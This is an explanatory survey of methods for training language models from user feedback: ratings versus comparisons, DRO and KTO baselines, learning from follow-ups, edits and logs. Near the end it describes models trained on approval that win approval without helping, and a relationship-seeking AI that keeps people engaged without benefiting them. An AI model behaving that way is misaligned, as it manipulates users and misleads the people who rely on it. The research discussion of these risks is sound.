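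The crowdworkers and GPT-3.5-Turbo also used the scale differently. Both rated about 80% of the answers above the midpoint, but the workers gave a large share of them the top score of 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a 7 to fewer than 5%. A developer who counted only a 7 as a thumbs-up would record many thumbs-ups from the workers and almost none from GPT-3.5-Turbo.

Shifting thresholds can't explain all of this. When Bansal and colleagues asked workers for their reasons, they found that people attend to different qualities in the two tasks. In one case, the workers who compared two answers chose the dense one and found the other dull. Those who rated the answers separately marked the dense one down heavily, partly for not following the instructions, a real fault that the first group missed. The disagreement is evidence that the two formats measure somewhat different things, but it doesn't establish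 that comparisons measure the right one.

Which feedback format appears better can depend on how the resulting models are evaluated. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Human judges compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca's win rate rose from 34% to 39% with the ratings and to 45% with the comparisons. When judges rated each answer separately, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings and 4.3 with the comparisons. Most evaluations of language models compare two answers, which may favour models trained on comparisons.

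### Learning a baseline for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues accept the cancellation argument but deny that it makes pairs necessary. If a single label needs a baseline, a developer can train a network to predict one. Their method, Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), starts from the same exact solution as DPO. Writing $V^*(x)$ for $\beta\log Z(x)$, the solution becomes

$$r(x,y)-V^*(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

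The left side of the first equation is how far an answer's reward exceeds the baseline for its prompt, and the right side is how much more likely the best policy makes that answer. The equation holds for every answer to every prompt. DRO therefore trains a policy $\pi_\theta$ and a baseline network $V_\varphi$, which reads only the prompt, to violate it as little as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DRO}}(\theta,\varphi)=\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)\sim D}\Big[\Big(r-V_\varphi(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big]$$

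Here $r$ is the recorded reward, for example 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down.

The best policy and its baseline bring this loss to zero, and Richemond and colleagues prove that no other combination does, provided that the data can contain exactly the answers the reference model can give. If the loss is zero, the equation holds for every possible answer. The policy's probabilities must also add up to one, and only one value of $V(x)$ satisfies both conditions. A developer can therefore train the two networks side by side without enforcing any link between them.

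To see why the condition is needed, suppose the reference model gives two answers to a prompt, each half the time, and the log contains only the first, with a reward of 1. Take $\beta=1$. The loss is zero if the baseline is 1 and the policy keeps giving the first answer 50% of the time, but also if the baseline is 0.5 and the policy gives that answer 82% of the time. The right choice depends on how good the missing answer is. Real logs lack this information for almost every prompt, because most users send a request once and get one answer. The baseline network has to estimate the baseline from similar prompts, which should work for requests to shorten an email but less well for a question nobody has asked before.

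For prompts A and B, the method behaves as defenders of comparisons would want. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the logarithm is zero and the best baseline is the average reward. An approval then counts for +0.1 on A and +0.8 on B. If $\beta=1$ and users either always or never approve of a given answer, the baselines rise to 0.93 on A and 0.30 on B as the policy improves. The trained policy gives approved answers 96% of the time on A, up from 90%, and 40% of the time on B, up from 20%.

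Baselines are common in reinforcement learning, where they usually serve only to reduce noise. When the policy writes fresh answers, adding the same amount to all their rewards makes no difference on average. Logged answers come from some other model, $\mu$, and Richemond and colleagues show that a wrong baseline then pulls the policy off target. If $\pi_V$ is the policy that results from training against a fixed baseline $V$, and $V^{\pi_V}$ is the baseline that would have suited that policy, then

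$$\Big|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\Big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y'}\Big|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\Big(1-\frac{\pi_V(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\Big)\Big|$$

The bound is zero if the baseline is right or if the policy still behaves like the model that produced the logged answers. A company can therefore tolerate a poor baseline better if it trains on recent answers from its own assistant, and changes the assistant only a little, than if it trains on old answers or another model's.

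Richemond and colleagues also argue that by using one reference point for a whole batch, KTO assumes that the partition function is the same for every prompt in it. In the example, a shared baseline would be 0.55, and an approval would count for +0.45 on both prompts. Ethayarajh and colleagues partly answer this by noting that the rewards implied by the best policy differ from the true ones only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and that such a shift never changes which policy is best. But this doesn't show that training on labels with a shared reference point reaches that policy.

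It is less clear how much a separate baseline for each prompt helps in practice. In one test, Richemond and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters on scored answers from UltraFeedback. It beat the starting model in 77% of comparisons judged by Google's PaLM 2. Replacing the baseline network's varying output with a single value per batch lowered the win rate to 72%. The loss is modest, but UltraFeedback's scores come from an AI judge and don't reflect the accidents and moods of real users.

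### Several labelled answers to one prompt

A developer can avoid predicting the baseline by having the model answer the same prompt several times. A person or program labels each answer separately, and the developer subtracts the average label from each one. Reinforcement learning on pass/fail checks often works this way, with a pass labeled 1 and a failure labeled 0. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem in two of ten attempts, each success counts for +0.8 and each failure for −0.2. If it solves an easy problem in nine of ten attempts, each success counts for +0.1 and the one failure for −0.9. When all ten attempts pass or all ten fail, every label equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, just as it would learn nothing from a tied comparison.

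With two answers, this approach turns into learning from a pair. Richemond and colleagues show that if the baseline is always the best one for the current policy, the DRO loss measures how much the quantity $r-s_\theta$ varies between answers to the same prompt, where $s_\theta$ is the implied reward from DPO. Nobody can measure variation with one answer. With two answers, the loss is proportional to

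$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)-\big(s_\theta(x,y_2)-s_\theta(x,y_1)\big)\Big)^2\Big]$$

and the baseline has cancelled. Replacing the difference in rewards with a mark for which answer won gives an existing method for learning from preference pairs. The benefit of a comparison therefore comes from having two answers to the same prompt, and a judge doesn't have to look at them together to provide it.

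The drawback is that product logs rarely contain several answers to the same prompt. Richemond and colleagues tried measuring the variation across a batch of different prompts instead. The resulting model improved on the one they had started from but did worse than the version with a baseline network. Few users would mark ten versions of an email, so the extra labels would have to come from annotators, an AI judge or a program. A developer could then give up the comparison format but would still depend on a source other than the user for the judgements.

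### Whether either answer is acceptable

The cancellation that makes pairs robust also hides whether either answer was good enough to send. In *DPL*, Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) call this missing quantity "baseline desirability". They point out that GPT-4 scored both answers equally in about 17% of UltraFeedback's pairs. They also say that a pair with two low scores is especially misleading, because a preference method may promote the less bad answer.

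Their remedy uses the scores as well as the ranking. If both answers in a pair score at least 7 out of 10, the model learns to imitate the better one, and the comparison isn't used. If one scores at least 7 and the other below 4, the model learns to imitate the first, becomes less likely to produce the second, and also learns from the contrast between them. If both score below 4, the model only becomes less likely to produce the worse one. A developer couldn't make these distinctions from preference pairs alone, and would have to collect scores separately for datasets that record only the winner.

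Ethayarajh and colleagues specify the missing information in their Theorem 4.2. They prove that raising the rewards of all answers to a prompt by the same amount changes how much people value those answers if the reference point stays fixed. Suppose that two answers have rewards of 1 and −1, that the reference point is 0 and that $\beta=1$. The first answer wins 88% of comparisons, and KTO's logistic curve gives the two answers values of 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 3 to both rewards leaves the win rate unchanged but raises the values to 0.98 and 0.88. Subtracting 3 from the original rewards also leaves the win rate unchanged but lowers the values to 0.12 and 0.02. No number of comparisons between these two answers could distinguish a user who is happy with both from one who is happy with neither.

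The theorem depends on the reference point staying fixed. If people expect more from an easy request, their reference point moves with the reward, and the values need not change. The reward level also matters little for choosing between policies, since the best policy is the same either way. It does matter for other decisions, such as whether to launch a product or hand a kind of request over to a human. Developers can recover some information about the level from comparisons in which one answer is a refusal, since an answer that loses to "I can't help with that" is probably not worth giving.

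### How much better one answer is

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out that ordinal comparisons don't record the size of an improvement, which can affect which model is judged best. A fix for a dangerous error in medical advice counts as one win, and so does a fix for clumsy style. Suppose that, across three prompts, one model makes the medical fix, worth 100 units to its developer, and another makes two stylistic fixes worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although the first is far more valuable.

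They prove that no method that learns only from such wins can always choose the best available model. Imagine two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their preference datasets are identical, so any training method gives them the same model, which is the wrong model for one of them. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt wouldn't change which model is best, because it changes every model's total equally. But the datasets don't record how much an improvement on one prompt is worth compared with an improvement on another.

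In principle, the Bradley-Terry model can infer how strongly people prefer one answer to another from how consistently they choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose to correct either an obvious spelling mistake or a dangerous medical error, so the two corrections would look equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgement per pair, which can't show how consistently people choose.

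Researchers collected more than 25,000 judgements in which annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. This took annotators roughly 6 to 10% longer than plain comparisons. A variant of direct preference optimization (DPO) was then trained to match the amounts. In one test, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge whole models. The variant chose the model they preferred in 90% of cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83%. In full training, the variant and DPO favoured the preferred answer on unseen pairs about equally often, at 52% and 51%. When pairs with larger stated payments were given more weight, the figures were 57% and 53%. DPO did better on purely stylistic differences, at 67% compared with 56% for the variant.

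None of this favors thumbs-up labels, which don't record strength either. Someone whose email came out slightly stiff and someone who received dangerous medical advice click the same button. The payments were also hypothetical, and each still compared two answers to one prompt. They support adding a measure of strength to pairs, but not replacing pairs with simple labels.

### The limits of unlimited comparisons

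Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that even an endless supply of comparisons can't make up for what each one leaves out. This holds even if the judges never err and developers can request any comparison. They describe a language model as having a set of strategies from its initial training, such as answering directly or checking each step. Further training teaches it which strategy to use for which prompt. The model can't identify the ideal strategy for every prompt, so it has to use the same one for many prompts that look alike.

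Comparisons show which strategy is better on each prompt, but not by how much. Suppose a model must use either a direct or a careful strategy for all of ten mathematics problems. On eight, both strategies reach the right answer, but the direct one is worth 1.0 and the careful one 0.9 because it takes longer to read. On the other two, the direct strategy fails and is worth 0, while the careful one is still worth 0.9. The direct strategy wins 80% of the comparisons, but its average value is 0.8, against 0.9 for the careful one. Labels for right and wrong answers would favour the careful strategy, which gets all ten right, while the direct one gets eight.

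Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model with $m$ strategies and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some set of values for which the best achievable model is better than the one the method produces by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{m}$. Random variation in people's choices reveals how strongly they feel under the usual Bradley-Terry model, but not under every rule for how people choose. If people choose an answer worth $u_1$ over one worth $u_2$ with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, then values of 0.02 and 0.01 produce the same choices as 0.8 and 0.4, and the worst-case factor grows at least as fast as $m$. A developer who relies on this variation therefore has to know which rule people follow.

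These are worst cases, and preference training has clearly worked for following instructions and for safety. Zhao and colleagues think the problem is most serious for reasoning, where a model often does better when it expresses doubt and rechecks its steps. They used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of an annotator and gave it two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. Only one answer in each pair backtracked, and Gemini chose the other in a substantial majority of cases. That choice is reasonable when both answers are correct, but it means that annotators can keep rejecting a habit that helps on harder problems. The experiment used no human annotators, though, and they might be more patient with backtracking.

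Under the same theory, fairly few numerical scores are needed to limit the loss. Zhao and colleagues adapt an earlier result on voting to show that a number of scores proportional to $\log^2 m$ is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor, however many strategies the model has. They suggest that developers could ask how strong a preference is, or have judges flag especially poor answers. In the ten-problem example, flagging the two failures would provide the information missing from the comparisons. However, the theorem assumes accurate scores, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to obtain them from people, whose standards differ.

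## The case for learning from users' own conversations and edits

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators are a poor stand-in for users because they lack the user's context. Someone who asks for a shorter email to a landlord knows the landlord, the boiler and the repair deadline, but an annotator who judges the answer weeks later sees only the request. The paper also argues that annotators bring their own opinions to the task, and that a company gets only as many judgements as it pays for, however many people use its product.

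Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of their contractors and, through the choice of prompts, to what OpenAI's customers valued. Customers are not always good proxies for end users either. A company may want people to spend as long as possible on its app, but those people may not want to.

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), a study of written posts, provides some indirect evidence that outsiders misread people. Six annotators marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, and the researchers compared these marks with the writers' own. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Annotators from the same group as the writer found on average 29% of the emotions that writers reported, and other annotators found 24%. But recognising an emotion differs from judging whether an answer was useful. Language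 models also beat the human annotators on most emotions, which supports using AI judges as much as it supports asking users.

A company could replace annotators with users and still collect preference pairs. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users two answers and asking which they prefer. Users have no obligation to choose carefully, so the method estimates how attentive each user is and uses that estimate to filter the pairs.

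Many researchers would rather use what people already write, because it can explain what was wrong with an answer. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of two comments, one calling an answer redundant but correct and the other calling a different answer compact but full of typos. Both comments might become a score of 0.8, although the two answers need opposite fixes.

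### What users write after an answer

Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of these messages, 27.1% were first requests and 40.4% were later requests for something new. Another 26.5% were what they call re-attempts with feedback, in which the user repeats a request with a correction, a clarification or an added demand. In one example, a user who had asked for a 2,000-word essay wrote back "i said 2000 + word". Only 4.8% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

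Re-attempts with feedback average 272 characters, compared with 725 for first requests. They make up 83% of user messages after the fifth turn.

The category is broad enough to include a user who read about the cultural meaning of hoods in an imaginary world and then asked how different social classes there see them, which could be plain curiosity. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection more strictly and found that 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no explicit feedback, whereas Jin and colleagues classed about 36% of follow-ups as re-attempts with feedback. How much of this is usable is disputed, but praise is very rare in both counts, probably because satisfied users tend to leave. A developer who turned these messages into unpaired labels would get roughly twenty undesirable answers for every desirable one.

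WildChat users also want different things. Jin and colleagues found that, among 5,000 of them, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Half wanted long, informative answers and 36% wanted concise ones. A model trained on the average annotator's choices would suit many of these people badly, even if the annotators had understood every request.

### Rewriting the answer that failed

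Jin and colleagues turn a user's follow-up message into a preference pair. Suppose the user replies to the shortened email with "You dropped the date". Given its old answer and this message, the model writes a new version with the date restored. The new version becomes the preferred answer and the old one the rejected. A model also summarises the user's past messages into a short description of how that person likes to be answered. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the description added to the prompt.

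Many requests have no useful follow-up. For these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores them given the user's description. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

For the rewriting method, Jin and colleagues were training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and didn't want it to learn from ChatGPT's text, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama regenerate the assistant's replies. The users had complained about ChatGPT's answers, though, and Llama's replacements may not have had the same faults.

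They compared both methods with versions that left out the information about the user. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are standard tests of how well a model answers requests, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The last column comes from WildChat conversations held out of training, for which OpenAI's o3 judged whether the user would prefer the model's answer to ChatGPT's original:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Held-out WildChat |
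|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites made without the follow-up | 34.7 | 50.0 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites made with the follow-up | 35.2 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the user's history | 77.0 | 64.4 | 47.9 |
| Reward model with the user's history | 77.9 | 64.3 | 51.3 |

Users' histories contributed almost nothing to the most striking result, the 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, since the same reward model scored 77.0% without them. On real users' requests, the follow-up added 5.7 points and the history added 3.4. These gains are useful, though smaller than the initial gains from training on rewrites or with a generic reward model.

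In a human study, ten participants preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 73% and 74% of cases. They were recruited to judge other people's conversations from WildChat, so they too had to guess what the users had wanted.

Jin and colleagues also tested the rewriting method on reasoning, and average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The training data covered only mathematics, but accuracy also rose on general science and knowledge questions. No real users took part. The researchers generated messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" from 10,000 faulty solutions in which human annotators had already marked the wrong steps. The experiment shows that a model can learn from being told where it went wrong, but it relied on annotators to find the errors.

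### The reward model behind the method

Nearly all the benefit of the rewriting method depends on a reward model, which the method appears to need only as a filter. The filter discards any rewrite that scores below the original answer, and any pair whose rejected answer is short or very poor, or scores far below the rewrite. Jin and colleagues report gains of 23.4 points on WildChat and 17.7 on the standard tests with the filter, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 without it.

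Both methods use the same reward model, Nexusflow's *Llama3-Athene-RM-8B*. Nexusflow doesn't state the training data in the model card, but Peng and colleagues list the model among conventional reward models, which developers typically train on large sets of preference pairs. If this one was trained that way, comparisons made by annotators or AI judges still determine which users' complaints count. Both methods also still train on preference pairs. Jin and colleagues tried imitating only the better answer in each pair, which did worse than DPO.

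A developer might be able to replace the reward model with one that learned from users. Peng and colleagues had an AI model grade WildChat follow-ups by satisfaction, dropped the neutral ones, and kept 186,000 answers with grades from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Their reward model learns the probability that an answer's grade $g$ exceeds each level, and scores an answer by its expected grade:

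$$R(x,y)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(g>k\mid x,y)$$

Each grade belongs to a single answer, so training doesn't need pairs of answers. On seven measures of reward-model accuracy, the 8-billion-parameter version beat Nexusflow's model on four and lost on three. It was much better at ignoring misleading style (69.7% compared with 51.4%) and slightly worse at predicting human preferences (62.5% compared with 64.6%). The two models started from different language models, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

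Data from many users also seems to help. Peng and colleagues' reward models improved when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users. Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten users who each contributed many conversations.

### Reading an answer again in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without both the second answer and the reward model. They rely on the fact that a language model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Their method puts the user's follow-up into the prompt, labelled as a future message to guide the answer, and measures how the probability of each token in the old answer changes. For the $i$-th token of the answer, the advantage is

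$$A_i=\log\frac{p_i^{\text{with}}}{p_i^{\text{without}}}$$

where $p_i^{\text{without}}$ is the probability that the policy gives the token after reading the conversation so far and the earlier tokens of the answer, and $p_i^{\text{with}}$ is the probability it gives the same token when the follow-up is in the prompt too. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. On average, this is the same as moving the policy towards the distribution it would have had with the follow-up in view.

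In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "YES" or "NO". The model answers "YES, water is wet.", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Given the objection, "YES" is still a good first word, but nothing should follow it. Suppose the comma had a probability of 0.5 before the objection and 0.025 after it. Its advantage is then $\log(0.025/0.5) = \log 0.05 \approx -3$, while the advantage of "YES" might be slightly above zero. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including "YES".

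This method works only if the model already follows instructions well enough to treat the user's objection as an instruction. A model that instead treated the objection as evidence about the preceding answer would make the wordy answer more likely, because wordy answers provoke such objections.

Unrelated follow-ups do little harm. When the user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the advantages were close to zero throughout, so the model learned almost nothing from the exchange. When the user instead wanted the email in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative advantages.

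For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection of WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. They trained on 14,000 conversations, which yielded about 50,000 answers with follow-ups. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models learned from reactions to another model's text. IFEval, in the third column, checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as length limits:

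| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B before preference tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B after preference tuning | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Qwen3-4B gained the most on AlpacaEval 2.0 but got worse on the hard prompts, which test mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably. Imitation of the logged answers can't explain the gains, because training Qwen3-4B to copy them lowered its AlpacaEval 2.0 score to 18.9. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, it still improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, to 50.7, but fell to 13.4 on the hard prompts.

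Of the methods in this section tested on real conversations, this one goes furthest in dispensing with preference data during training, but the two Olmo rows show that it is far from replacing that data altogether. Preference tuning raised Olmo 3's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 34.3 to 50.4, while learning from follow-ups raised the same starting model's score only to 35.2. The comparison is rough, because the amounts of data differed and one of the judges used to create Olmo's preference pairs was an AI model, whose judgments may resemble those of the benchmark's AI judge. Still, learning from follow-ups mostly refined models that other training had already made into capable assistants.

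The method adapts quickly to individual users, at least simulated ones. In one test, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. They warn that a user could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour in the same way, since the method doesn't distinguish fair corrections from manipulative ones.

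### Written replies compared with labels

Luo and colleagues offer another way to learn from text without scores. They place the feedback before the request and train the model to predict the answer that received it. With enough examples, the model learns the distribution

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p(c\mid x,y)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

where $c$ is the feedback, $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ receives it, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the chance that an average answer to the prompt does. To get good answers, the developer supplies glowing feedback in advance and lets the model write an answer to match.

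The denominator acts as a baseline that adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. An answer that always earns a certain compliment becomes only 1.1 times as likely if the prompt is easy and 90% of answers earn it, but five times as likely if the prompt is hard and only 20% do. This adjustment needs no second answer or separate network, provided that the model learns the distribution accurately. However, compliments are scarce in real logs. Luo and colleagues hope that a model can infer what a purely positive comment implies from many mixed ones. In pilot experiments, their method matched or beat methods that train on scores.

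*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether text teaches more than a label. Language models played a student who wanted homework without telltale signs of AI such as bold text, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. After each reply from these simulated users, a judge model marked the previous answer as good, bad or neutral. If the reply also contained a correction, the judge condensed it into a hint, and training compared token probabilities with and without the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the whole follow-up.

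The researchers counted how many sessions each model needed before its first answer satisfied the user in three sessions in a row. When one model served all three users, it took an average of 14.1 sessions with labels alone, 29.7 with hints alone and 10.3 with both. A hint contains more information than a label, but nearly every reply can yield a label and many contain no hint. These results support adding hints to labels and count against using hints alone. The preferences were simple enough for a program to check, which probably made the labels more effective. A user with a subtler complaint would be harder to satisfy using good-or-bad labels.

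### Turning logs into rules

Developers can also have a model write down what a user seems to want. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a writing assistant that works this way. After a user edits a draft, a language model guesses the preference behind the changes, such as "bullet points" or "informal". For a new request, the assistant finds the most similar past requests, merges their stored preferences, and adds the result to its prompt. The model's weights never change, so the method uses no preference data of its own and leaves earlier safety training alone. Users can also read and correct the stored preferences. In tests with GPT-4 simulating the user, the assistant's drafts needed less editing than those from several alternatives.

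Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, pool feedback from many users instead. Their system, UNO, turns each conversation into explicit rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and stress the effect on society. The model then rewrites its answer to follow these rules, which produces a preference pair.

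UNO trains directly on only some of these pairs. It groups similar requests and has the model predict the rules for each request without the log. If the predictions are close to what users said, the feedback only refines what the model can already do, and UNO uses DPO to train a small add-on to the model. If they are far apart, the feedback may contain something new or may be wrong, and the model has no way to distinguish the two. In that case, UNO trains a critic to predict the rules from a request and a draft. The main model writes a draft and revises it using the critic's predictions, so a doubtful rule never changes the main model's weights.

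The critic needs no pairs, but UNO as a whole still depends on them. On one set of tasks, with short requests and long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 untrained and 77.1 with UNO. DPO on all of UNO's pairs lowered the score to 70.4. Looking up the rules and adding them to the prompt also lowered it, to 71.5 or 72.4 depending on the search method. Stored preferences did help in Gao and colleagues' tests, but their simulated user had fixed tastes for each kind of document, whereas UNO's rules came from varied tasks and often didn't suit a new request. UNO's logs in these tests also came from a simulated user. In a separate test on real WildChat conversations, UNO beat the alternatives according to Peng and colleagues' reward model.

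### Learning from edits

An edit can supply a preference pair without any interpretation. If the user types the repair date back into the email, the product has both the model's draft $y$ and the user's version $y'$. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that one edit yields three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate, the two versions form a preference pair with $y'$ as the winner, and the number of changed words is a penalty the model can learn to reduce.

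They work out when each is useful from an assumption about how people edit. Let $q(y'\mid x,y)$ be the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy. They assume that

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

so that if the ideal policy favours $y'$ over $y$ by three to one, users change $y$ into $y'$ three times as readily as the reverse. Pairs made from edits then follow the Bradley-Terry model, which justifies training on them with DPO.

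How well imitation works depends on how thoroughly users edit. If users produce the ideal text with probability at least $\gamma$, whatever draft they receive, then editing reduces the distance between the drafts and the ideal to at most $1-\gamma$ times the original distance. At most a fifth remains when $\gamma=0.8$, but up to nine tenths may remain when $\gamma=0.1$. Training a model to imitate more of the edited texts doesn't remove this remaining distance. DPO avoids this limit because it needs only the direction of the improvement, but it needs pairs that cover the kinds of answers the policy might give.

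Misra and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a larger model in the user's role. A thorough user fixed everything that was wrong with a draft, and a partial user fixed only some of it. They trained on edits from one or the other and then measured how much editing the thorough user still had to do, as a share of the draft's length:

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
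|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped with summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did better than imitation with partial edits but did badly on summaries with thorough edits, where the user had to change more words than the draft contained. The last row comes from a program that tried the three trained models on new requests and gradually settled on the one whose drafts needed the least editing. It was not the best in any column, but its largest shortfall from the best result was smaller than any other method's.

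People already edit drafts from writing and coding assistants, so their edits provide preference pairs with little extra effort, but edits are of little use for a question about inheritance tax. The amount of editing is also a crude measure of quality. Restoring the repair date takes three or four words and adjusting the email's tone might take thirty, yet the missing date is the worse fault. Misra and colleagues assume that an unedited draft required no work from the user, which is true if the user sent the email as it stood but not if they gave up and wrote their own.

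## The case that user approval is the wrong target

Critics of learning from users think that users often approve of responses by mistake, and that a model trained on approval becomes better at winning approval than at helping. For example, a user who doesn't notice that an email about a broken boiler is missing the repair date will give it a thumbs-up, choose it over a clumsier draft that includes the date, and send it unedited, then perhaps wait a month for the boiler to be fixed. A label, a comparison and an edit log would all record the same mistaken approval, so changing the format of the feedback can't correct it.

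### Acting against one's own wishes

Many companies judge their products by what users do, such as how long they stay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. Refilling a salad bowl would have been fine, but the host can't tell from an empty bowl alone whether the guest wants more.

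Their model, which they built for feeds of posts and videos, divides a user into an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treats the reflective part's wishes as the person's real ones. An item is worth $\bar v$ on average while the reflective part is interested, and viewing it costs $W$, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, the reflective part stays interested with probability $q$. Once it has lost interest, the user leaves unless the impulsive part reaches for another item, which happens with probability $p$ each time. For a user who visits at all, the expected benefit $S$ and the expected number of items viewed $T$ are

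$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Let $\bar v=3$ and $W=1$. If $q=0.75$ and $p=0$, the user views four items on average and gains 8. If $q=0.5$ and $p=2/3$, the user also views four items on average but gains only 2. A company that records only the length of visits can't tell these users apart. If $q$ stays at 0.5 while more compulsive content raises $p$ from 0 to 0.8, the average visit grows from two items to six and the user's gain falls from 4 to 0. Beyond that point the user would lose by visiting, so they stay away. Visits are therefore longest when the user gains nothing, even if the company sincerely wants to make users happy.

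Content can also keep people engaged by taking longer than it needs to, as when an assistant uses five messages for an answer that would fit in one. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide if none of the content is very compulsive and all of it is about equally valuable. They suggest that companies check whether these conditions hold by using satisfaction surveys, which yield too little data to replace behavioural records.

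Giving a thumbs-up is more deliberate than watching another video, so the model applies best to logged outcomes such as return visits. Some evidence suggests that it applies to AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly an AI model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, how much people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI diverged from how much they wanted to continue with it. Using it brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, but their continued wanting would have counted as success if success were measured by return visits.

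### Errors that users discover later

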